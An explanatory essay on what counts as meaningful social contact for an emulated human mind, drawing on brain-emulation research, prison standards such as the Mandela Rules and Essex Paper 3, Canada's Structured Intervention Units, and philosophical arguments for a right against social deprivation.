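# What counts as meaningful social contact for an emulated mind

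## Emulated minds and the idea of a minimum of company

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular human or animal brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model of how its cells work together, and run the model. If the copy were good enough, and if software can have experiences at all, the result would be a mind with the memories and habits of the original person or animal. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal, but philosophers have been asking for more than a decade how people ought to treat such minds. Company is one thing an emulated mind might need.

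Suppose a laboratory runs an emulation of a woman who died at sixty. She lives in a comfortable virtual room, and several times a day engineers send her test prompts that ask her to repeat a list of numbers, name the object in a picture or rate her mood from one to ten. She has no other visitors. In one sense she has more human contact than a hermit, because real people address her and read her answers. But they contact her only to run these tests, and she has no way to start a conversation about anything else. Most people would probably say she is alone, but would find it harder to say what would have to change for her to have company.

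### What an emulation is, and why it needs a body

An emulation is a mind produced by running a detailed software model of a particular brain. The standard account comes from Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which describes a model so faithful that it has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain" (quoted in Bartlomiej Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability*, 2022).

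The words about causal structure matter because a program can imitate a person without sharing that person's causal structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs but need not reproduce the internal dynamics behind them, and an emulation as one that produces the outputs by running the same dynamics. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

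The same is true of loneliness. A chatbot trained on the dead woman's letters might complain of being lonely because she did so in the letters, whereas her emulation would complain because it contained a working copy of whatever in her brain had made her lonely. A social animal's need for company comes partly from its brain, which registers whether others are near, drives the animal to look for them, and produces distress when the search fails. A faithful copy of the brain should reproduce all of this, whether or not its makers had any use for it.

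The need might fail to carry over because the model leaves out the relevant biology, which could happen with present methods, or because somebody edits the need out. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could give digital minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy. An operator could presumably try to make the woman content with her test prompts. But they also warn that radical changes to a biological person's psychology risk destroying personal identity, and this seems to apply equally to an emulation of a particular person. If the woman were edited so that she no longer wanted company, she might not be the person the laboratory set out to copy.

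She also needs a body of some kind. Brains work by sensing and acting on the world, so an emulated brain without a body and an environment would not function properly, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an account of a talk by Sandberg. The usual answer is a simulated body, or virtual body, though a robot body in the ordinary world is another option. For a virtual body, software translates the model's neural activity into movement and speech, and translates light, sound and bodily signals such as hormones back into neural input. The virtual body limits the kinds of contact she can have. If its skin registers nothing, no visitor can comfort her by taking her hand. Sandberg also suggested in the talk that online worlds like *Second Life* might turn out too boring to live in.

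An emulation can experience time at a different rate from the people around it. Its speed ratio is the number of seconds it experiences for each second of clock time. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from extra life. If so, it is presumably also the right measure of how long a mind has gone without company. At a speed ratio of 1,000, an engineer who leaves the laboratory at six in the evening and returns at eight the next morning leaves the woman alone for about nineteen months of her time, and one who leaves for the weekend leaves her alone for about seven years.

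An emulation could also run slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal's brain in real time strains today's hardware even with simplified neurons, so an early emulation might well experience an hour's visit as a few minutes. Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can interact properly with outside society.

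### What researchers have emulated so far

Progress is mostly confined to very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its complete wiring about ten times. Models that join its nervous system to a simulated body and environment now reproduce some basic behaviours. Researchers also have complete wiring diagrams, known as connectomes, for the adult fruit fly, and whole-brain models that predict which of its neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Several teams have imaged the entire brain of the larval zebrafish finely enough to see its synapses, though the connections were still being traced and checked when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025. Embodied models of the fish reproduce its reflex of swimming along with a moving background.

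Mammalian brains have been densely reconstructed only in small pieces. The largest piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping their connections. No method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and the best result for the worm is around half.

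Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any actual person's wiring, so they could not be any particular person's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues set a baseline that a model must meet to count as even a candidate emulation: a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond) and a time resolution of microseconds. No existing model does well on all the dimensions they scored. Most still largely omit neuromodulation, which may matter a good deal for social needs because one neuromodulator, the peptide oxytocin, is involved in bonding among mammals.

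The boldest claim since that survey came in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts its size at more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a company video in which the insect stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. One of the founders said that the work closed the loop from perception to action for the first time in a whole-brain emulation.

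There are good reasons to discount this. Philip Shiu and colleagues had already published most of the brain model in 2024, and The Decoder noted that Eon had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the original scan covered the brain but not the rest of the fly, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. The model also has no plasticity, so it cannot form long-term memories and could never come to know another fly.

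In September 2026, a newer connectome, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, prompted hobbyists to connect the virtual fly to video games and a crypto trading account. One Reddit user worried that they were torturing it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault explains that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong or slow each synapse is. The simplest fly simulations fill this gap by giving every neuron the same properties and scaling every connection by a single constant. These facts do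 not settle what is conscious, which is partly a philosophical question, but they make the present virtual fly a poor candidate for a mind that could feel a lack of company.

### Whether an emulation could feel

Every argument about what company an emulation is owed depends on emulations being able to feel. Whether they can is disputed, and better brain scans may not settle it.

The case for consciousness in an emulated mind starts from physics. Chomanski quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that consciousness is a product of the brain, brain cells obey physical laws, mathematics can describe those laws to any precision, and computers can solve the equations, so the possibility of consciousness in a simulated brain has to be taken seriously. The last step is the weak point, because solving the equations for a process is not obviously the same as undergoing it. *From Simulating to Duplicating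 the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, whereas a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and the same causal processes. If feeling depends on those properties, an ordinary computer could run a perfect model of the woman's brain without anyone being conscious. Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, suggests that consciousness might arise from the way neurons pass information between electrical and chemical form. An emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail than its advocates expect, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

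Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious. Chomanski assumes only that successful emulation is likely enough to justify thinking about the ethics now. This weaker assumption is enough to make the question of company worth asking, though anyone who rejects both will conclude that the woman is not conscious and that nobody owes her company.

Sandberg proposes a rule for treating virtual animals before we know whether they can suffer. The abstract of his paper calls it a principle of analogy. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he says researchers should start by assuming that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original animal had, and should "treat it correspondingly". He doesn't claim that an emulated mouse feels pain, only that it could. Because wrongly assuming it felt nothing could make it suffer, whoever runs one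 should treat it as they would a real mouse. For example, he suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

The principle leaves room for judgement about when a network warrants concern. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that he once switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he stepped on walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern.

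Applied to company, the principle gives a starting presumption that if keeping a real animal alone would be wrong, so is keeping a faithful emulation of it alone. It does not show what would relieve the emulation's isolation. *The Interests of Digital Minds* makes a related point about laboratory guidelines, which call for housing that suits the species and for an enriched environment. These guidelines can inspire rules for digital minds, but what suits an animal may not suit a digital mind, since the two may differ in many ways. For example, a real rat's companion has to be another rat in the cage, while an emulated rat's could be a copy of itself or a program.

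### The social floor

The woman in the virtual room cannot go out and find friends. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one party is vulnerable to another when it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski applies the definition to an emulation's needs in general, but it fits company closely. The laboratory decides who may enter the room, by what channel and how often. It also controls her speed ratio, so it can make her experience more time alone between visits without cancelling any. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so she would be less vulnerable if many independent people could supply what she needs, or if rules limited the laboratory's freedom to refuse.

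A social floor would be one such rule. It would forbid anyone from keeping an emulation with less than a minimum of company. That minimum is much less than the company that would make an emulation's life go well, just as a rule against starving prisoners requires much less than good meals. The woman might have the required company and still find her visitors dull.

Isolation is thought to be harmful because social animals depend on others for safety and comfort, and become stressed when separated for long. In people, prolonged isolation is associated with anxiety, depression and increasing difficulty telling what is real.

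Nobody has yet defined a minimum of social contact for emulations, but older work on humans includes prison reformers' attempts to define "meaningful human contact" and the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee's argument for a human right against social deprivation. Both concern people whose possible companions were mostly other humans. The laboratory has more options. It could place the woman with other emulations, including copies of herself. It could let biological humans visit her by text, voice, video or virtual reality, to talk with her rather than test her. Or it could give her a simulated companion, a program that behaves like a friend and is presumed to feel nothing, which would be cheap to run and available at any hour and any speed.

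## How prison standards define meaningful human contact

Prison law comes closest to setting a written minimum for social contact. Since 2015, the United Nations' definition of solitary confinement has depended on whether a prisoner has "meaningful human contact", and prison services, inspectors and campaigners have had to work out what that requires. Like the laboratory with its virtual room, a prison has a reason to count as meaningful whatever contact is easiest to provide.

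### From Istanbul to Rule 44

The phrase goes back to *The Istanbul Statement on the Use and Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2007), which 24 psychiatrists, lawyers, prison researchers and other experts adopted at the International Psychological Trauma Symposium. The statement describes prisoners who spend nearly the whole day alone in their cells and have very little meaningful contact. They still meet people, but these contacts are "seldom freely chosen, are generally monotonous, and are often not empathetic". The group thought the central harm of solitary confinement was that the remaining contact gives many prisoners too little social and psychological stimulus to stay well.

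As remedies, the group also suggested that staff spend more time with prisoners, that prisons allow more visits and more social activities with other inmates, and that they arrange in-depth talks with psychologists, chaplains and local volunteers. The experts considered it especially important for prisoners to maintain and develop relationships with family and friends outside. They also warned that isolating prisoners in small groups may sometimes do similar harm to isolating them alone, which bears on any plan to relieve an emulation's loneliness by confining it with one or two others.

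Manfred Nowak, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, belonged to the group, and in 2008 the United Nations published the statement as an annex to one of his reports. The phrase entered the UN's own standards on 17 December 2015, when the General Assembly adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules, a revised set of minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners. Rule 44 defines solitary confinement as confinement "for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact".

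A prison can therefore avoid the label of solitary confinement by letting the prisoner out for longer or by bringing somebody in. What the second option requires depends on the meaning of "meaningful human contact", which the rule does not explain. Róisín Mulgrew, who lectures in criminology at the University of Galway, points out that the European rules use the same phrase and do not define it either.

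### The criteria of Essex Paper 3

The main attempt to fill the gap is Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre's *Essex paper 3* (2017), which came out of an expert meeting at the University of Essex on 7 and 8 April 2016. It offers initial guidance on the Mandela Rules and reflects what a broad majority of the participants agreed, but it is not binding on governments. It covers meaningful human contact in only a few paragraphs, on pages 88 and 89.

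The experts wrote that "meaningful human contact" describes the "amount and quality of social interaction and psychological stimulation" that people need for their mental health and well-being. They then set out what such contact has to be like.

Meaningful human contact has to be face to face, which in a prison means that two people are in the same place and can see each other. It also has to be direct, which the experts explained in two slightly different ways, once as "without physical barriers" and once as "direct rather than mediated". A glass screen in a visiting room is a physical barrier, even if the visitor is sitting a metre away. A telephone puts no barrier in the room, but it mediates the whole conversation. A prison inspector might mark down both without needing to distinguish them. The difference matters for an emulation, because she could have a virtual room with no barriers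 in it and still depend on a channel for every word a visitor speaks.

Contact must also be more than fleeting or incidental and, as a separate requirement, "continuous rather than abrupt". A guard who stops at the door for one minute on each of thirty rounds spends half an hour with the prisoner in total, but the two never have a conversation.

The two people must also have genuine dialogue and an empathetic exchange. The experts did not say how an inspector would recognise empathy, which is probably the hardest criterion to check. It seems to require at least that the other person notices how the prisoner is and responds to it. Dialogue presumably requires that the prisoner can raise a subject as well as answer questions.

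The last criterion is that contact must not consist only of interactions required by prison routine, a criminal investigation or medical necessity. A nurse who comes to dress a wound and stays to talk can count, but a regime fails the criterion if people only ever come to dress wounds, count prisoners or ask about the crime.

Under the experts' definition, staff do not provide meaningful human contact when they bring a food tray, mail or medication to the cell door. They may be face to face with the prisoner, and may even be kind, but the visit lasts seconds and happens because the prison has to deliver these things.

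The other example is prisoners who shout to each other through cell walls or vents. The experts rejected this because contact has to provide "the stimuli necessary for human well-being", which they took to imply sustained and empathetic interaction. Shouting at someone you cannot see rarely allows much of that. Still, this case is harder than the first, because the prisoners are equals, they talk by choice and not because a routine requires it, and they could go on for hours. There is also a practical reason to exclude it, though the experts did not give it. If shouting through vents counted, a prison could keep everyone locked in their cells and still claim to provide meaningful contact.

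The Essex experts accepted contact with prison staff, outside staff, other prisoners, family, friends "or others", in any combination. *Baroness Hollins final report*, which deals with people with learning disabilities in solitary confinement in British hospitals, excludes all time with the institution's staff and conversations that happen through medical necessity. Its definition also includes relationships and a presence in the community. By this definition, an emulation whose only visitors worked for the laboratory would have no meaningful contact, however good the conversation, whereas the Essex experts would count visits from the laboratory's engineers if they came to talk.

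The Istanbul Statement complains that isolated prisoners seldom choose their contacts freely. The Essex paper quotes this complaint in a footnote but does not include choice among its criteria. A prisoner who spends his days with a chaplain he dislikes could apparently still have all the contact the standard requires.

The woman's test prompts fail on almost every count, for much the same reasons as the food tray.

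### Two hours a day in Europe

Rule 44 defines a practice that prisons should avoid, but it does not require anyone to provide human contact. Rule 53A of the European Prison Rules, revised in 2020, goes further by requiring prisons to offer at least two hours of meaningful human contact a day to prisoners they separate from others for security or safety. The Council of Europe's *Revised Rules and Commentary to Recommendation CM/Rec(2006)2 of the Committee of Ministers* (2019) explains "meaningful human contact" by repeating the core of the Essex passage, which the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture had already adopted in its reports on prisons.

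The commentary then makes the standard more flexible. Family visits count, and visits from doctors, lawyers, staff or chaplains may count, but whether a given visit was meaningful must be assessed case by case. Rule 53A also requires the prison's director, or someone acting for the director, to visit every separated prisoner daily. The commentary treats these visits as opportunities for meaningful contact, but cautions that a visit may not qualify if it is "only fleeting and unstimulating".

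Another part of Rule 53A requires the prison to do more to increase a prisoner's contact with others the longer the separation lasts. A similar rule for emulations would have to specify whose clock to use. At a speed ratio of 1,000, one day of the woman's life takes about 86 seconds, so two hours of contact in each of her days would take roughly seven seconds of an engineer's time. If the engineer instead spent two hours with her in each of his own days, each visit would last 83 of her days, and she would then be alone for two and a half years before the next one.

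### Canada's Structured Intervention Units

Canada has tried requiring a set number of hours of human contact in its federal prisons, and independent researchers have published detailed figures on the results. After courts in British Columbia and Ontario ruled against the old system of segregation, the government replaced it on 30 November 2019 with Structured Intervention Units, which are cells in 15 penitentiaries for prisoners who cannot safely stay with other prisoners.

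The *Structured Intervention Unit Implementation Advisory Panel 2022 to 2023 Annual Report* quotes the responsible minister's promise to Parliament that inmates in the units "will be out of their cells for at least four hours daily", with at least two hours of meaningful interaction. The law that Parliament passed requires the Correctional Service of Canada only to provide "an opportunity" to spend four hours a day outside the cell and "an opportunity" to interact with others for two. The words "meaningful human contact" appear in the section on the units' purpose, but the two-hour duty refers simply to interacting "with others", through activities that include programmes and leisure time.

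People in Parliament raised doubts about the scheme, according to records on openparliament.ca. Ivan Zinger, the federal ombudsman for prisoners, told a committee that if the new units occupied the old segregation cells, interaction would take place through food slots. Most segregation areas had no common rooms. A member of Parliament later asked whether there was any agreement on what meaningful human contact meant and "whether the inmate's opinion counts for anything" in defining it.

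The criminologists Jane Sprott and Anthony Doob did the first outside analysis, using prison service records they obtained in 2020. An earlier advisory panel's term had ended before it could get them. Sprott and Doob (2021) compared the new duties with Rule 44. They reasoned that the units might differ enough from solitary confinement to be lawful if the service followed the rules, but it often had not. The radio station CJME reported that they found about one in ten prisoners in the units had spent 16 days or longer in excessive isolation. The service answered that the law required it to provide the *opportunity*, in a statement that VICE World News quoted in *Canada Is Torturing Inmates With Solitary Confinement, Study Says*.

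Much of the argument since then has been about how far offering a prisoner an hour of company differs from the prisoner getting it. Sprott and Doob later joined the advisory panel, which in *Mental Health and the SIUs* called an offer an inadequate measure of compliance. The panel returned to the point in the *Structured Intervention Unit Implementation Advisory Panel 2023 to 2024 Annual Report* (2024), using the service's own figures. The service had offered prisoners time out of their cells on 85 to 96 per cent of the available days, but the corresponding figures for prisoners actually being out of their cells were 23 to 38 per cent.

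Those figures cover any time out of the cell, including time alone. The figures for contact are also poor. In 2023, among prisoners with at least 16 available days in a unit, 48.7 per cent did not get their two hours of contact on more than half of those days, up from 44.7 per cent the year before. Of the 621 prisoners behind the 2023 figure, about 53 per cent averaged half an hour or less out of their cells, and another 45 per cent averaged between half an hour and an hour.

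Prisoners' refusals of the offers cannot account for most of the shortfall, because the panel found that about half of the 621 had refused to leave their cells on 35 per cent of their days or fewer. A refusal also doesn't show that a prisoner wants to be alone. In its final report, *Solitary Confinement and the Structured Intervention Units in Canada's Penitentiaries* (2024), the panel noted that an offer might mean standing alone in a bare exercise yard at minus 20 degrees, or entering a common room with someone likely to be aggressive. Sometimes going to the yard meant giving up a chance to phone home, so a prisoner who chose to talk to someone by phone could still be recorded as refusing an offer.

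The final report, dated 5 December 2024, extends the figures to June of that year. In the first half of 2024, 318 prisoners, or 47.5 per cent of those with at least 16 available days, missed their two hours on most of those days. The panel blamed both the legislation and how the service had carried it out, and saw no sign of improvement. The duty could be met, though. In 2023 about 69 per cent of longer-stay prisoners in the Pacific region missed their two hours at least half the time, compared with about 25 per cent in the Prairies.

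These numbers may make the service look better than it is. They come from its own administrative data and measure only time, and the panel had no adequate way to assess the quality of what prisoners were offered. Some of the hours counted as contact might not have satisfied the Essex experts. The panel's members had also seen isolating conditions in other parts of the prisons, where the two-hour duty does not apply and the service keeps no data on isolation. Fifteen months after the law took effect, the head of the service had said that it no longer practiced solitary confinement.

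An emulation's operator could avoid the rule in the same ways. The laboratory could log a daily invitation to a chat that the woman had good reason to decline, or move her to a server where the rule did not apply.

### Whether telephone and video count

The official guidance on remote contact is less strict than "direct rather than mediated" suggests. The European commentary repeats that the contact must be face to face, but adds that telephone, mail and electronic contact "may also contribute". It does not say how much they contribute, or whether they could ever be enough on their own.

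The Correctional Service of Canada's current instructions to staff, *Guidelines 711-2* (2025), give priority to meetings in person. When these are not possible, staff should offer alternatives such as video visits and phone calls. The guidelines treat barriers separately and define them as physical objects between people, such as bars, security glass, cell doors and hatches. Staff must make every reasonable effort to avoid barriers and must record each use and the reason for it. A manager must review the risk assessment for a barrier every day it remains in use.

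The Essex experts saw some value in mediated contact. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that the family contact prisons should protect during solitary confinement includes contact by means other than visits. But they also repeat a warning from the Special Rapporteur on Torture that new devices let prisons keep people under close surveillance "with almost no human interaction". The woman in the virtual room could suffer an extreme version of this if her operators recorded the activity of every neuron in her model and never spoke to her.

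Europe and Canada both treat remote contact as a supplement to, or substitute for, meeting in person. Ranking in-person contact above remote contact makes sense when a meeting is possible and somebody has decided against it. A biological visitor cannot enter the woman's room, so her case is closer to those in which Canadian staff use video because they have no better option. How much a person gets from video or voice is a separate question, which experiments have studied.

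### Criteria for contact and criteria for prisons

Some of the Essex criteria seem to describe company itself, while others describe conditions under which people in prison usually have it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether contact without the feature could still give a prisoner the company he was missing. Suppose two old friends talk for an hour through a glass screen. The screen probably makes the hour worse, but they still have each other's company. Now suppose a guard sits in a prisoner's cell for an hour, facing him, and ignores everything he says. This contact is face to face, direct and unbroken, but it gives the prisoner no more company than he would have alone.

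| Essex criterion | What it does | What it would ask of an emulation's company |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic exchange | Describes contact | A visitor who notices how she is and responds to it |
| Genuine dialogue | Describes contact | Freedom to raise subjects, disagree and ask questions back |
| More than fleeting, and continuous | Describes contact | Enough unbroken time, measured in her own experience |
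| Not only routine, investigation or medical necessity | Describes contact, with a list made for prisons | Visits that are not only for tests, maintenance or research |
| Face to face | Mostly stands in for contact | Possibly a visitor whose face she can see through her virtual body |
| Direct, without barriers or mediation | Stands in for contact | Impossible with a biological human |

These stand-ins for good contact are useful in a prison because an inspector can see a glass screen but not empathy. Contact that isn't direct usually happens through a hatch in a door, so removing screens and hatches probably also removes a good deal of bad contact. The two-hour minimum is useful for a similar reason, since hours are easier to measure than the value of a conversation.

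"Face to face" is the least certain entry. People might need to be physically near someone, or able to touch them, for its own sake, and a faithful emulation would presumably inherit that need. But a virtual body could meet some of it. If an emulated person can see a visitor's expression and feel a hand on her arm, it is hard to say the meeting isn't face to face just because software produces what she sees and feels.

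### The literal and the purposive reading

If "direct rather than mediated" is read literally, no biological human can give an emulation meaningful contact, because software has to turn whatever a visitor says or does into input for the simulated brain. A robot body would not help, because its cameras and microphones would also mediate the contact. It is also unclear whether another emulation would count as "human". A strict reader could conclude that nobody can give an emulation meaningful human contact, and that every emulation is in solitary confinement from the moment it starts to run.

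Someone might take this conclusion as a reason never to make emulations, but it is useless as guidance on how to treat one that already exists. It treats an emulated woman whose sister talks with her for an hour every evening the same as one who gets only test prompts.

Rule 5 of the Mandela Rules also gives a reason to doubt that the rules were meant to have such a result. The rule, which ODIHR and Penal Reform International's *Guidance Document on the Nelson Mandela Rules* (2018) prints in full, requires prisons to make reasonable adjustments so that prisoners with disabilities have full and effective access to prison life. A deaf prisoner with a cochlear implant, which converts sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, hears his visitors only through a device, yet it would be absurd to say that this puts him in solitary confinement. The comparison is imperfect because his visitors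 are still in the room. But it shows that a device can make contact possible, whereas the prison standards were mostly written with devices that replace contact in mind.

The Essex experts wanted prisons to interpret the standard in good faith, "conscious of its intent and purpose", and not just literally. On a purposive reading, contact counts if it gives people the social interaction and stimulation they need to stay mentally well. Mediation then matters only to the extent that it interferes with this. A long video conversation with a friend could count for the woman, while an engineer's prompts would still not count. The experts judged the food tray and the vents this way, by asking whether such contact could serve the rule's purpose.

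As another aid to interpretation, they cited Rule 5's general principle that prisons should minimise the differences between prison life and life at liberty. (The full rule covers only differences that lessen prisoners' responsibility or the respect due to their dignity.) The principle is less helpful here. Life at liberty for a prisoner means roughly the life of people outside, but for the woman it could mean the life she remembers, the lives of her biological visitors, or the life of an unconfined emulation, and none exists to compare her with.

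A custodian can stretch the purposive reading. The Essex experts used purpose to reject contact that looked adequate on paper, but a custodian can just as easily use it to approve contact that is merely convenient. The laboratory might argue that test prompts provide psychological stimulation, that the woman's mood ratings are stable, and that the purpose has therefore been met. But the laboratory would have written the mood questions itself, and it might even be able to edit her so that she gave better answers. Canada's prison service drifted far from a rule that set numerical requirements, and a rule that states only a purpose would presumably be easier to bend. Under a literal criterion, an inspector who finds a glass screen does not have to win an argument about well-being.

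A reasonable compromise would be to let purpose override only the criteria that are proxies for contact, and only where the emulation's situation makes them impossible to meet. The laboratory could then rely on a video link, because no biological visitor can be in the room. It could not claim that the woman does well enough without dialogue, or that a series of interruptions adds up to a visit. The laboratory would have to prove its case, and outside inspectors would assess the contact she had received rather than what she had been offered. It would also help to give her some choice of company, which the Essex paper left out. A custodian can always claim that a visit served its purpose, but that claim is harder to defend if she keeps asking not to see the visitor again.

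These safeguards would not settle every case. A program with no feelings could hold a long conversation with her, remember what she said last week and respond warmly when she was unhappy. The Essex experts did not have to decide whether that would be an empathetic exchange, because their list of possible visitors included only people.

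## What a minimum of company is meant to protect

Contact can be judged by its purpose only if people agree on the purpose, and the one the Essex experts named, mental health and well-being, is vague. Philosophers have tried to say more exactly why people need company and what that need entitles them to demand. Most of the debate concerns an argument Kimberley Brownlee made in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* (2013) and expanded in her book *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020).

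### The right against social deprivation

By social deprivation Brownlee means a persisting lack of minimally adequate access to decent human contact. It has nothing to do with income, and a rich person can suffer it. Her argument has four steps:

1. Human beings have a basic right to whatever is necessary for a minimally decent human life, including a real prospect of enjoying their other rights.
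2. Without adequate contact, people cannot develop or keep their basic cognitive, physical, emotional, linguistic and social abilities.
3. Those abilities are part of a minimally decent life, and people also need them to make use of their other rights.
4. Adequate contact is therefore necessary for a minimally decent life, and human beings have a basic right to it.

The idea of a basic right comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who pointed out that malnutrition can stop people exercising any right that requires clear thought. Brownlee says isolation can do the same. She cites prisoners who forgot facts, hallucinated or could no longer follow simple instructions. She also cites a US military study of about 140 naval aviators imprisoned in Vietnam, who found isolation as agonising as any physical abuse, and the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who linked chronic loneliness with high blood pressure,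 weaker immunity and earlier death.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is uneven. Links between loneliness and illness do not prove that loneliness causes the illness, and Brownlee grants that other features of prison could explain some of the prisoners' decline. But the argument requires only that people break down when they have almost no company, and the evidence for that is much stronger.

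She also calls the right secure, meaning that nobody loses it by behaving badly. If the emulated woman had this right, the laboratory could not punish her for refusing to do her tests by cancelling her visits.

### Chosen solitude and bad company

Monks, nuns, explorers and astronauts go without company for long periods, and nobody has wronged them. Brownlee compares them to people who fast, whose hunger does not breach their right to food. The right she defends secures access to company, which people may decline. According to Stephanie Collins's review in *Mind*, Brownlee's book adds the condition that willing recluses must keep their social abilities and continue to prefer being alone. Coverdale (2022), in *Social connection, interdependence, and being sure of ourselves*, doubts that all of them lack company. A Carmelite nun she knows of withdrew from the world but lives among her Sisters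 and, as the nun would see it, with God.

Whether solitude is really chosen depends on the alternatives. A person who withdraws from neighbours who hate her has hardly chosen to be alone, and the emulated woman might prefer an empty room if everyone who entered it wanted a list of numbers from her.

Company can also be so brutal that it amounts to deprivation. Brownlee likens putting a prisoner in a cell with a deranged inmate to giving a starving person contaminated water, since neither meets the need. Yet she reports that many people who have been in solitary confinement say any companion, however horrific, is better than none. At a 2021 event (proceedings edited by Lars Cornelissen), she described Gregory P. Smith, an Australian who lived on the streets for close to twenty years. He preferred being hit by the police or passers-by to being ignored, because they were at least engaging with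 him.

These reports fit her comparison better than she suggests. Desperate people drink dirty water because it does relieve thirst, and a violent cellmate may relieve some of a prisoner's need for company. A prisoner who would choose him over nobody must need company badly, but that doesn't make the cellmate acceptable company. For the same reason, an operator could not defend a cruel visitor by pointing out that the woman asked him to come back.

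### The need to be of use

The book adds that people need to give company and support as well as receive them. *Ethical Dilemmas of Sociability* (Brownlee, 2015) had already described a desire to be needed and depended on as part of being human. In the symposium that Cornelissen edited, Brownlee gives the example of an old person who is cared for by a different worker every week. The care may be excellent, but the old person never gets to ask how the worker's daughter is or whether the car is fixed. *The Lonely Heart Breaks* (Brownlee, 2016) calls this kind of wrong "social contribution injustice". Brownlee doesn't think anyone has a right to be given a friend, only a right to the means to try to matter to somebody.

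The prison standards hardly mention this need, though an empathetic exchange is presumably mutual. The laboratory's research depends on the emulated woman's answers, so in one sense she already contributes a great deal. But nobody there depends on her as a person, and any other emulation would do as well. To meet this need, her visitors would have to tell her something about their own lives and let her respond. The laboratory would also have to let her keep her memories of them. If it restored her from the same saved copy every morning, each visitor would be a stranger again, and she would be worse off in this respect than the old person with the changing carers.

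### Everyday exchanges and close ties

Alexandra Couto, in *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, thinks Brownlee's 2013 argument protects too little, because she reads it as covering only basic interactions, such as a chat with a bus driver, neighbour or colleague. She distinguishes these from meaningful relationships, the close and lasting ties people have with friends and family. Brownlee's later book also discusses lasting connections, but links them to a separate right to contribute. Couto would protect opportunities for close relationships directly, even for someone whose friendship adds little to the other person's life.

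One of Couto's cases is a prison that schedules its breaks so that inmates always meet different people. They get plenty of basic interaction, but no friendship has time to form. In another, a prisoner lives among people whose language she barely understands. Couto also argues that close ties need privacy, which would be a serious problem for an emulated woman whose operators can record everything she says and perhaps the neural activity behind it.

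Couto's first argument for ranking close relationships higher is that love or friendship appears on nearly all philosophers' lists of what makes a life go well, while basic interaction appears on none, except possibly Martha Nussbaum's. She then suggests that a chat with a shopkeeper is good in itself only to the extent that it resembles a closer relationship, for example because the shopkeeper seems to enjoy seeing you. She also thinks motives matter. If you discovered that a friend had taken money to spend time with you and pretend to like you, she suspects you would no longer think the relationship valuable in itself.

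Couto's main support is a thought experiment about two pills. In a society ravaged by pandemics, people take a pill that stops them suffering from the lack of physical and everyday contact. They still want close relationships and conduct them mostly online. In another society, a disease makes the emotions of close relationships deadly, so people take a pill that stops them wanting such relationships, though they still meet others every day. Couto finds both pills disturbing but only the second horrifying. She concludes that people have a more fundamental interest in close relationships than in basic interaction.

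The comparison is not quite even, because people who take the pandemic pill keep their friends, and talking to friends presumably includes plenty of ordinary chat. They therefore lose less basic interaction than the others lose of love. The most valuable contact is also not necessarily the most urgent. Couto says in a footnote that the main problem with solitary confinement seems to be the complete absence of interaction, not the lost chance of friendship. A social floor might therefore have to secure everyday contact first, even if close ties matter more over a whole life. Couto's cases still show how to arrange that contact. Sending the woman the same few visitors need not take more hours than sending her a stranger each time, and it leaves open the chance that she will make a friend.

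### Whether anyone owes another person company

In *What's Wrong with Being Lonely?*, Laura Valentini objects that company is mostly something people ought to give out of kindness, and that the lonely have no right to it. She imagines Gertraud, who is thirty and has a good job, leisure and all her civil liberties, but no close relationships. If Gertraud wants to be left alone, there is no problem. If she is grumpy, spreads rumours and bullies people, her loneliness is bad for her, but it is hard to say who has wronged her.

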